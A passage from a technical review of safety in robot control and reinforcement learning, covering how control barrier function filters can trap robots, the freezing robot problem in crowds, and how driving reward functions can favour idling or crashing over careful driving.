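where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. In the car-following example, $h$ was the gap minus 5 m and $\alpha(h)$ was $\tfrac12 h$. A function $h$ qualifies as a control barrier function if every safe state offers at least one action that meets this condition.

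Let $k(x)$ be the action that the original controller, called the nominal controller, proposes. At every moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u \; \|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above.}$$

If the proposal breaks the condition, the solution is

$$u = k(x) + \mu\, g(x)^{\top}\nabla h(x),$$

with $\mu > 0$ just large enough to meet the condition exactly. The correction pushes only in the direction that raises $h$ most efficiently, and it takes no account of where the goal is.

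### Where the push and the correction cancel

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out where a filtered machine can come to rest. They assume that without the filter, the nominal controller would bring the machine to the goal from any starting point, and the machine would stop only there. Any other point where the filtered machine can rest is an undesired equilibrium.

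The derivation is short. At such a point the filter must be active, since the nominal controller alone would keep the machine moving. An active filter meets its condition exactly, so $h$ changes at the rate $-\alpha(h)$. Nothing changes at a resting point, so $\alpha(h)=0$ and therefore $h=0$. The machine has stopped on the boundary of the safe set. Setting its velocity to zero then gives the second half of the condition:

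$$h(x_*) = 0, \qquad f(x_*) + g(x_*)k(x_*) = -\mu\, g(x_*)g(x_*)^{\top}\nabla h(x_*), \quad \mu > 0.$$

The left side of the second equation is the motion the nominal controller would produce, and the right side is the negative of the filter's correction.

Suppose a robot is small enough to treat as a point and sets its own velocity, so that $f=0$ and $g=1$. Its nominal controller drives straight towards a goal at $(0,0)$, at 0.25 m/s for each metre remaining. The robot starts at $(8,0)$, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred at $(3,0)$, directly between the robot and the goal. Let $h$ be the squared distance from the robot to the obstacle's centre, minus 1, and let $\alpha(h)=h$.

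| Distance to the obstacle's edge | Proposed speed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.50 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.25 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.13 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 1.03 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0 m | 1.00 m/s | 0 m/s |

The robot slows down and stops against the obstacle at $(4,0)$. There the controller proposes a velocity of $(-1,0)$ and the gradient is $(2,0)$, so adding $\mu=\tfrac12$ times the gradient to the proposal gives zero. A sideways step would lead round the obstacle, but on this line it would not help meet the filter's condition and would only move the action further from the proposal, so the optimisation never selects it.

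At $(2,0)$, on the near side of the obstacle, the controller pushes the robot away from it. Cancelling that push would require a negative $\mu$, so the robot can move away.

Doubling $\alpha$ makes the filter less cautious, so the robot drives at full speed until it is less than a metre from the obstacle, but it still stops in the same place. Mestres and colleagues show that an undesired equilibrium does not depend on $\alpha$ or on which barrier function describes the safe set.

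### Saddle points and traps

How much a stopping point matters depends on how many starting points lead to it. In the example, a robot that touches the obstacle slightly to one side of the line slides further to that side. Its angle $\theta$ from the line, measured at the obstacle's centre, grows at $0.75\sin\theta$ radians per second. The stopping point is therefore a saddle point, which attracts the robot along one line and repels it in every other direction. Starting 1 cm off the line, the robot takes about seven seconds to slide a quarter of the way round the obstacle, then continues to the goal. Small disturbances would normally free a real robot in the same way, though it could barely move for several seconds first.

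A different nominal controller turns the same point into a trap. Suppose the controller corrects sideways deviations from the line more strongly than it drives the robot forward, as a lane-keeping vehicle might. When the robot starts to slide round the obstacle, the controller pulls it back. By the criterion that Mestres and colleagues derive, the point becomes a trap in this layout when the sideways correction is more than four times as strong as the forward drive. At five times, a robot that touches the obstacle within about 41 degrees of the line slides back to $(4,0)$ and stays there. Two new saddle points, one at each end of that arc, separate the robots that get stuck from those that get past.

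Without the filter, both controllers reach the goal from every starting point, so testing them alone would not reveal the trap. Nor would checking the eigenvalues of the unfiltered system, the usual measure of how quickly a linear controller converges. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for a robot that can move in any direction around a round obstacle, a linear controller with any given pair of negative eigenvalues can produce either a trap or a single harmless saddle point. An engineer can therefore always choose a linear controller that avoids the trap in this setting.

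Mestres and colleagues construct a curved obstacle that traps the system under every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal, though a nonlinear controller might escape. In another example, every point on a line segment is a stopping point. A disc-shaped safe area with no obstacle in it can also contain a trap if the controller's route to the goal goes outside the disc.

### How many stopping points, and what else can happen

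Mestres and colleagues assume that each stopping point is either a saddle point or a trap, which attracts all nearby states. For a machine with a two-dimensional state, they can show without locating the stopping points that a single bounded obstacle has one more saddle point than traps around it, so the total is odd. The example had one saddle point and no traps under the first controller, and two saddle points and one trap under the second.

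The paths that lead into the saddle points divide the plane into as many regions as there are saddle points. Each region contains exactly one point that attracts trajectories. One of these points is the goal and the rest are traps, so there is one fewer trap than there are saddle points. If the safe set is bounded and in one piece, there are as many traps as saddle points, possibly none of either.

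Mestres and colleagues draw on a 1987 result showing that, when a machine must avoid a bounded obstacle, no continuous controller can bring it safely to its goal from every starting point. Some routes pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a continuous controller has to change from one to the other somewhere.

A filtered machine can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. In two dimensions, a steep enough $\alpha$ rules out endless loops, but in three dimensions it may not. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a spherical obstacle of radius 1. The system circles in a loop of radius 0.92 on the side of the obstacle away from the goal, and no choice of $\alpha$ or $h$ removes the loop.

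The machine may even drift away forever. For any linear system with fewer independent actions than state dimensions, there is a safe set containing starting points from which every controller that maintains safety lets the state grow without limit. When the boundary of the safe set is bounded, as it is around a single obstacle of finite size, a steep enough $\alpha$ prevents the drift.

Several obstacles create further stopping points where their boundaries meet. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the cancellation condition to this case by giving each active constraint its own non-negative weight. If two overlapping discs of radius 1 m, centred at $(3, 0.8)$ and $(3, -0.8)$, replace the single obstacle in the example, their edges form a notch at $(3.6, 0)$, on the far side from the goal.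 The original controller, which drives straight at the goal, gets stuck there from all nearby positions, because moving to either side would take it into one of the discs.

Reis and colleagues also review ways to remove deadlocks. One transforms the map so that irregular obstacles become balls that move out of the machine's way, and another rotates the function that guides the machine to its goal. A third uses neural networks to predict how long a deadlock will last and adjusts $\alpha$ while the machine runs. In the setting that Mestres and colleagues analyse, changing $\alpha$ cannot remove a stopping point, but it changes the path through the safe set and so may keep the machine from reaching one.

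### From designed controllers to learned ones

These counts apply only to nominal controllers that would reach the goal from every starting point without a filter. An engineer can prove that a simple hand-designed rule does this, but can rarely prove it for a neural network. A learned policy may stop in open space for reasons unrelated to the filter, and the analysis does not cover such stops.

The cancellation condition carries over to learned policies more easily. If a policy proposes a smoothly varying action that pushes straight into the boundary, the filter will bring the machine to rest there. Adding a filter to a policy after training therefore carries the same risk as adding one to a hand-designed controller.

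A policy trained with the filter active can learn to go around an obstacle instead of stopping against it, because stopping earns no reward for progress. If its action depends continuously on the state alone, the 1987 result still applies and the policy gets stuck from at least one starting point, though such points may form only a single line. Adding randomness to its actions, or giving it a memory of recent ones, can get it past the obstacle from those points too.

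*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) tested what a learner gains from a barrier function. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 1.5 m × 1.5 m arena with one obstacle, whose position it knew. It drove at 0.2 m/s, and the policy controlled only its turning. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for touching the obstacle. Contact did not end the run, so a robot stuck inside the obstacle kept losing points.

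The researchers trained soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Oh and colleagues also used, in four ways, each with ten random seeds and 5 million steps:

- **Plain SAC** had no barrier function.
- **Filter** replaced the policy's action with a safe one whenever the robot came too close to the obstacle.
- **Reward** left the action alone but penalised the policy for differing from what the filter would have done.
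- **Decay** blended the filter's action with the policy's near the obstacle and steadily reduced the filter's share to zero.

They then tested each policy with the filter switched on and with it switched off.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | Return near zero: safe, but never reaches the goal | Negative return |
| Filter | Reaches the goal | Drives into the obstacle |
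| Reward | Return near zero | Negative return, apparently random movement |
| Decay | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal and avoids the obstacle |

Plain SAC with a safety filter added after training is a clear example of safe but undesired behaviour. The filter kept the robot away from the obstacle, but the policy had never learned to reach the goal, and the filter could not correct that.

The policy trained with the filter depended on it. Its estimates of future reward were high even inside the obstacle, because the filter had always kept it from learning what happened there. The decay method at first produced a policy with similar estimates, but those inside the obstacle fell as the filter's protection faded. Towards the end of training, this policy almost never came close enough to the obstacle to trigger the filter. It could even drive out of the obstacle and continue to the goal.

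The reward method performed badly, but it also trained without the filter, so its robots faced the same mounting penalties as plain SAC. The comparison shows that the reward method's penalty could not replace the filter, but it did not test the two together.

Guerrier and colleagues also ran policies from the simulation, with the filter off, on a real four-wheeled robot that started facing the obstacle. Ten real trajectories closely matched the simulated ones, including the filter-trained policy's route through the obstacle and the decay-trained policy's route around it. Cameras in the room supplied the robot's position, so the test did not cover errors in the robot's own sensing.

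This experiment provides little evidence about standing still, because the robot moved at a fixed speed unless the filter slowed it. The filter also penalized changes in speed much more than changes in turning rate, so it mostly steered the robot past the obstacle, which a filter that can only brake cannot do.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot moving through a crowd has to forecast where people will be in a few seconds and avoid those places. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rejects every forward path as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

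Suppose a robot in a corridor 6 m wide meets two people walking towards it, each 1.5 m from a wall and 3 m from the other. The planner forecasts each person's position separately. It keeps the robot at least 0.5 m plus two standard deviations from each forecast position to allow for error, and the standard deviation starts at zero and grows by 0.25 m per second. There is now a free gap of 2 m between the people and 1 m between each person and the nearer wall, but all three gaps close two seconds into the forecast. If the robot would take longer than that to reach the people, the planner finds no path past them, although there is plenty of room.

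An obvious remedy is to limit the uncertainty. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes earlier work that used more detailed models of how each person walks, or that held the uncertainty at the level of the sensor error. Holding the uncertainty constant is reasonable if the robot keeps replanning, because the robot will have better information by the time it meets anyone. Another method is to accept gradually more risk later in the plan. Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a survey of 138 works, describe this as suitable for crowds but warn that such planners still depend on accurate predictions and may become overly conservative under uncertainty.

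Better forecasts of each person's path solve only part of the problem. If people walk shoulder to shoulder across the corridor, a perfect forecast of their present course leaves no gap, although they would make room for someone coming the other way. Trautman shows that a planner can freeze or take a long detour in such cases even when it knows every individual trajectory. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

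The evidence supports the claim that removing uncertainty is not enough to solve the problem. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) likewise argues that models of independent walkers are insufficient for crowds, however detailed they are. Trautman and Krause's conclusion that uncertainty has "little to do with" the problem is too strong as a statement about causes, because growing uncertainty alone closed the gaps in the corridor example.

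### Forecasting people and robot together

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people jointly, so that the forecast includes how they make room for each other. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) sets out the planning step. Write $\mathbf{f}^{(R)}$ for the robot's future path, $\mathbf{f}$ for everyone else's and $\mathbf{z}_{1:t}$ for all observations so far. The planner looks for the most probable combination:

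$$(\mathbf{f}^{(R)}, \mathbf{f})_* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{f}^{(R)},\,\mathbf{f}} P(\mathbf{f}^{(R)}, \mathbf{f} \mid \mathbf{z}_{1:t}).$$

The robot follows its part of that combination until the next observation arrives, and then the planner repeats the calculation.

In a simple example, a robot and a pedestrian approach each other, and each can go straight on or step aside. Considered separately, each goes straight with a probability of 80 per cent, so a planner that forecasts only the pedestrian predicts an 80 per cent chance of collision if the robot continues. A joint forecast considers both choices together and excludes the combination in which both go straight, which had a probability of 64 per cent, because people do not knowingly walk into each other. Rescaling the other three combinations gives 44 per cent to the pedestrian alone stepping aside, 44 per cent to the robot alone doing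 so, and 11 per cent to both. The robot now has a path forward, but taking it may depend on the pedestrian giving way.

Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, at densities of up to nearly one person per square metre. The most developed joint planner, which also modelled the different places people might be heading, performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to its surroundings became inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Overcaution therefore made the robot less safe as well as slower. These planners used statistical models of walking and did not learn by trial and error.

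It is still difficult to say how far a robot can rely on cooperation. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ORCA, a well-known rule that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding a collision, in simulations based on recordings of real pedestrians. ORCA caused no collisions when the simulated people reacted to the robot. When they replayed their recorded paths instead, the robot collided in 26 per cent of runs. Real pedestrians probably fall between these two cases, since most people make room but some are not looking.

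### Learned policies that keep moving

Learned methods are designed to keep the robot out of places where it would get stuck. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians are going, marks out a potential freezing zone in which the robot might have to stop, and steers the robot around it. It combines this calculation with a learned policy for avoiding collisions.

HiCrowd makes a robot follow people who are going the same way. A learned policy picks a point for the robot to follow, and a conventional planner steers towards it while keeping clear of anyone within its short forecast. The policy is rewarded for reaching the goal, for getting closer to it, and for matching the speed and direction of a nearby group. When trained without the reward for matching a group, the policy learned more slowly but eventually followed crowds too.

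Zhu and colleagues compared HiCrowd with the same planner heading straight for the goal, with ORCA, and with two earlier learned policies, CrowdAttn and SARL. The table shows the results of 500 test runs in which the pedestrians replayed recorded paths and did not react. A run timed out if the robot took more than three times as long as a straight drive to the goal.

| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Timed out | Share of time at zero speed |
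|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Planner alone | 76% | 9% | 15% | 5.6% |
| ORCA | 61% | 26% | 13% | 4.4% |
| CrowdAttn | 55% | 44% | 1% | 0.5% |
| SARL | 24% | 71% | 5% | 1.4% |

Adding the learned policy eliminated the planner's timeouts, but collisions rose from 9 to 12 per cent. Most of the runs that had timed out now succeeded, but a few ended in collisions. In denser artificial crowds there was no such trade-off, and collisions fell from 9 to 1 per cent. CrowdAttn and SARL rarely timed out, but only because they usually hit someone or reached the goal first. A low rate of freezing is therefore not enough to judge a controller by unless its collision rate is also known.

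Time at zero speed is also a poor measure of failure. When the simulated pedestrians did react, ORCA timed out in 23 per cent of runs with recorded starting points and goals but stood still for only 1.3 per cent of the time. Most of the delay must have come from slow driving and detours.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a policy among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a space 3 m square and tested it at higher densities, with up to 21 pedestrians, or 2.3 per square metre. A heavy penalty for collisions can teach a robot to freeze, so they added a smoother penalty for getting too close to people. They reduced the weight of this penalty as more people gathered nearby, because otherwise the total would grow with the crowd until it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

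The policy stood still for less than 1 per cent of the time and reached its goal in more than 98 per cent of runs at every density. With 21 pedestrians, it reached its goal without touching anyone in 86 per cent of runs, and after touching someone in about one run in eight. ORCA, which was given everyone's exact position and speed, reached the goal without touching anyone in 75 per cent of runs.

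The contribution of the added signal is less certain. With 21 pedestrians, the policy still had a collision-free success rate of 80 per cent when trained without the signal, and the same rate when trained with the signal at full weight regardless of crowd size. At the densities used in training, all three versions performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues compared them only on this measure, so the results do not show which part of the design prevented freezing.

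Zhu and colleagues also tested HiCrowd outside simulation, in 20 trials in a crowded science museum, and saw no collisions or freezing. The robot often had about ten people to get around. For safety, it drove itself only while a supervisor walking beside it held its handle, so visitors may have made more room than they would for a robot alone.

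## What reward functions prefer: crashing, idling or driving

In the earlier example of idle, careful and fast driving, idling became the best choice once the price of harm was high enough. When the harm is a crash, the penalty that has this effect depends on how often the policy crashes. Let arrival earn a reward $R$, let a crash cost a penalty $C$ and end the trip, and let $p$ be the probability that a trip ends in a crash. A car that stays parked earns 0. Driving therefore pays only if

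$$(1-p)R - pC > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \frac{R}{R+C}.$$

With $R=1$ and $C=99$, driving beats idling only if the policy crashes on fewer than 1 per cent of trips. A novice policy that crashes on 20 per cent of its trips has an expected return of $0.8 - 19.8 = -19$, so it does better by standing still. A policy that crashed on only 0.5 per cent of trips would earn 0.5 on average. The novice needs practice to become that good, but it loses an average of 19 points on each practice trip. Training therefore pushes it towards standing still, where it gets no more driving experience.

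The engineer could penalise idling, but the novice starts to drive only if the penalty for an idle episode exceeds 19. A penalty of $I$ moves the threshold crash rate to $(R+I)/(R+C)$, so a penalty of 19 raises it from 1 to 20 per cent. If the penalty stays in place after training, it also affects the skilled driver. On an icy road where every driving policy crashes one time in ten, setting out would still have a higher expected reward than staying parked.

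If arrival earns nothing, the threshold is zero, and even a skilled policy earns no more by driving than by idling. *DriveMind* (2025), which presents a driving system guided by vision-language models, includes baselines whose reward only penalises collisions. A policy trained on such a reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, settled at a speed near zero.

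### When a cost for time makes a crash attractive

Engineers often discourage idling with a penalty for every time step, which also applies to a moving car. Suppose an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and a completed trip takes 300. When the novice crashes, it does so halfway through the trip on average, so its trips, including completed ones, last 270 steps on average. The table shows the expected return of three policies, with the best policy in the last column.

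| Cost per step | Idle | Crash on the first step | Drive like the novice | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −99 | −19 | Idle |
| 0.02 | −20 | −99 | −24.4 | Idle |
| 0.05 | −50 | −99.1 | −32.5 | Drive |
| 0.3 | −300 | −99.3 | −100 | Crash |

A penalty of 0.02 per step adds up to 20 over an idle episode, more than the 19 that seemed sufficient. The novice still does best by standing still, because the penalty also applies while it drives. Driving scores higher than standing still only when the penalty exceeds about 0.026 per step.

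With a penalty of 0.3 per step, crashing immediately scores highest of the three policies, because it ends the episode and stops the penalties. Above about 0.33, even a driver that never crashes would score lower than one that crashes on the first step. For a trip of 900 steps, that threshold falls to about 0.11, so a penalty that works on short trips can favour crashing on long ones.

### The audit of 2021

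In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked what published reward functions actually rewarded. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the researchers wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

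In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included shaping, meaning extra reward for behaviour that the designers thought would help. Some designers rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, others for steering straight or for not changing lanes. One reward encouraged greater distances from other vehicles, which gives a car that should follow another an incentive to fall behind.

The researchers then compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. They presumed that any reasonable group of people would choose the parked car. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

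Crashing can easily score higher than idling when reward accumulates along the way. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10 km trip leaves it with 2 points, while a parked car has none.

The calculation shows which trips the reward functions score higher, but the trained cars may have behaved differently. Knox and colleagues added up rewards without discounting them, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. An undiscounted sum is the right way to judge the stated goal, but a learner that discounts heavily may rank the same two trips differently.

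### Indifference points

The other two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but this alone does not show that they penalised crashes enough. Knox and colleagues therefore added a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and asked at what crash rate driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. At that rate,

$$G_{\text{idle}} = (1-p)\,G_{\text{arrive}} + p\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

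where $G$ is the return of each trip. They converted the result into a distance per collision. Each crash comes with $(1-p)/p$ completed trips and half of a failed one, so for trips of length $\ell$ the distance is

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)\ell.$$

With $R=1$, $C=99$ and trips of 10 km, this comes to 995 km. Under the same reward function that kept the novice parked, a car that crashes every 1,000 km would therefore score higher by driving than by staying parked.

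For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States travel per police-reported collision when legally drunk. None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than these drivers. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply, but leaving it out does not change the finding.

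A reward function needs a very large crash penalty to enforce human-level safety. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) cites an estimate of 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States. At that rate, driving a 10 km trip would have the same expected reward as idling only if the penalty for a crash were about 80,000 times the reward for arriving.

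Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money as one way to justify such numbers. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a passenger values a trip at 20 dollars, the trip is worth taking only when the chance of a death is below about one in 580,000.

Designers had mostly set their reward weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. A designer who sees a car refuse to move can make it drive by lowering the crash penalty, so this process may favour lenient penalties.

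### Does a large penalty trap the learner?

Requiring human-level safety through the reward can seriously hinder learning. With a penalty of 80,000, the novice that crashes on every fifth trip has an expected return of about −16,000. Under this reward, not driving is better than driving with the current policy, so the learning algorithm could get stuck at standstill.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reply that a lenient penalty is the wrong cure. Training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the designer can make the penalty small at first and raise it as the policy improves. Driving beats idling as long as

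$$C < R\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $R=1$, a policy that crashes on 20 per cent of trips keeps driving if the penalty is below 4. At a crash rate of 5 per cent the limit is 19, and at 0.1 per cent it is 999. No fixed penalty suits the whole of training, because one low enough to keep an unskilled policy driving is far too weak for a skilled one. The proposal keeps the true penalty fixed as part of the task but temporarily discounts it, removing the discount before training ends.

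Raising the penalty during training works if the policy improves at least as fast as the penalty rises. If the penalty rises faster, the learner goes back to standing still. A Lagrange multiplier also adjusts a penalty during training, but it does so according to measured cost and has no fixed final value.

*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) used such a schedule for driving on unstructured terrain. It began with milder penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raised them to full strength over the first 2 per cent of training. The stated reason was to keep the policy from settling on standing still, which may look like the safest choice. The policy was trained entirely in a simple simulator and then drove two real vehicles for 17.3 km without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h.

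Besides the gradual penalty, two other rules discouraged stalling. Every positive reward along the way was proportional to progress, and stopping short of the goal ended the episode without any reward. The successful drives therefore show that the combination works, but not how much the gradual penalty contributed.

### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some newer designs avoid this problem by making progress the main reward and keeping the explicit crash penalty small. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the car 100 points for completing its route, spread evenly along the way. Offences such as speeding reduce the points earned at that moment. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 further point, a penalty kept small so that the car would not be penalised for starting to drive.

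Most of the deterrent against crashing is the future reward that a crashed car can no longer receive. Training used a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second. A car driving at 5 m/s on a 1 km route earns 0.05 points per step, so its discounted future reward for progress is about 5 points. A car that crashes therefore loses about 6 points, including the explicit penalty of 1 point.

In another simulator, nuPlan, every episode lasted 15 seconds even if the car had finished its route. A car that had finished had no more reward to lose by crashing, so the policy drove aggressively and was less likely to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore assigned 60 of the 100 points to time spent without a major infraction and 40 to progress.

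Knox and colleagues' tests also apply to these rewards. The table leaves out discounting and minor offences and is based on the assumption that a crashed car never arrives. Its last column gives the crash rate below which driving earns more than idling.

| Reward | Arrive | Idle | Crash halfway | Driving pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with $R=1$, $C=99$ | 1 | 0 | −99 | 1% |
| Jaeger and colleagues, main version | 100 | 0 | 49 | Any crash rate |
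| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan version | 100 | 60 | About 50 | 79% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 57% |

The main version of CaRL's reward fails the 2021 test because crashing halfway through a trip earns more than staying parked. The nuPlan version passes, but driving still earns more on average than staying parked even when almost four trips in five end in a crash, which can't be seen by comparing only the crash with the parked car.

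Lenient rewards have nevertheless produced fairly careful drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated cars on recorded traffic scenes, giving them 1 point for reaching the goal and deducting 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. On 10,000 new scenes, 99.8 per cent of cars reached their goals and 0.44 per cent collided. This worked because, among policies that drive, those that avoid collisions still earn the most. The same reward would be much less effective at making a car refuse a trip that no policy can drive safely.

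That collision rate is also still high by road standards. Each scene lasted at most nine seconds, so a rate of 0.44 per cent means roughly one collision per half-hour of driving.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained one policy to control many simulated cars and gave each car a random collision penalty weight between 0 and 1, which the policy could see. In about a fifth of pairs of cars, at least one has a weight below 0.1, yet 49 per cent of collisions involved such a car. Raising the weight for leaving the road reduced the number of incidents up to about 0.25 but made no visible difference beyond that. The response can therefore level off at a penalty well below the one that an indifference calculation would give.

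*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison of trips into a general measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of trips with the ranking by return, and runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete reversal. If a person ranks arriving first, idling second and crashing last, but the reward function swaps the last two, then two of the three pairs agree and the coefficient is one third. Because every misordered pair counts equally, a reward function could score highly over a long list of trips and still rank a crash above a safe trip.

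### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A learner that receives reward only on arrival may wander for a long time before it first reaches the goal. Shaping provides earlier guidance, but it can change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping never does. The designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough score of how promising it is, and adds to every step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

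$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the episode never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

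If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that stands still 100 m from the goal receives $0.99\cdot(-100)+100 = +1$ at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A car that drives to the goal at 10 m per step receives 10.9 points on the first step, 10.8 on the next and so on, and its discounted total is also 100. A car that backs away to 200 m loses 98 points on the first step and then receives 2 per step forever, which again comes to 100. Because the three totals are equal, any difference in return between the cars comes from the original reward.

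If an idle car is still 100 m from the goal when time runs out after 100 steps, it has collected only about 63 points, while a car that reached the goal has the full 100. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) avoids this difference by requiring every state in which an episode can end to have a potential of zero. The last step then gives the idle car the missing points. A car that crashes 60 m from the goal likewise receives 60 points on impact, which only brings its total up to the same 100.

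This guarantee limits what shaping can do about stalling. If idling was the best policy before shaping, it remains the best afterwards. The gap between any two policies also stays the same, so the novice that loses 19 points by driving still loses 19. Shaping can help the learner find out sooner which actions lead to the goal, but it cannot make driving score better than idling for a learner that drives badly. The rising penalty that Knox and colleagues propose can, because it temporarily changes how the policies rank.

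The guarantee also doesn't ensure faster learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for instance by steering exploration away from useful states. The potential can change during training without affecting which policies are best. According to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is an open question how quickly rewards can change before learning becomes unstable. The same question applies to penalties that rise during training.

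### Bonuses that pay for standing still

Naive shaping adds a bonus for good-looking behaviour without the subtraction that makes the totals equal. Suppose a car earns 0.1 points for each step in the centre of its lane and 1 point on arrival. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that stands in the centre forever earns 10 points. A car that drives to its goal in 100 steps earns about 6.3 from the bonus and 0.4 from the discounted arrival reward. Idling earns more than driving for any arrival reward below 10 points.

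*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step favour longer episodes. A bonus given once at a milestone cannot grow with episode length, though it may still change which route is best.

Such bonuses remain in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for each collision-free step as a current reward term. A parked car earns this bonus as reliably as a moving one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a reward for staying near the lane centre, combined with safety rewards, can lead a car to keep following others at low speed. The survey nevertheless describes shaping as effective in practice and reward design as an open problem. Some designers add terms to counteract the bonuses, such as the idle penalty in *CORAL* (2026).

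Jaeger and colleagues observed the problem in Roach, an earlier learned driver whose reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. At a red light, Roach earns the full speed reward for standing still. Lights in the simulator stayed red much longer than green, so the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green phase and collect the reward again at the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached a green light.

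The two rewards were also compared directly, using a driving score out of 100 that combines distance completed with infractions. PPO updates its policy from batches of experience, and larger batches speed up training across many machines.

| Reward | Score with batches of 256 | Score with batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, mainly progress | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batches and Roach's reward, the car did not drive at all on many routes, because standing still already earned high rewards for position and orientation. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. The progress reward was better only with larger batches, when each update drew on more experience. It did worse with small batches, which shows why designers use shaping.

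A reward for progress gives the same average score to a car that always stops exactly halfway as to one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, a weakness Knox and colleagues had already described. Most passengers would prefer the second car, since a cancelled trip leaves them at home instead of stranded on the road.

### How large a penalty has to be

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards are. It considers undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends in either an acceptable state or an unsafe one.

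Their simplest example shows why a penalty can be too small. Each step costs 1 point, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state costs 1 point in total, that route scores −1 and the route to the goal scores −2, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. If the penalty is above 2, the best policy is to go to the goal.

The general formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, written $\kappa$ here, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 if actions always have their intended effect and 0 if they make no difference. If the task reward per step lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for entering an unsafe state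 should be just below

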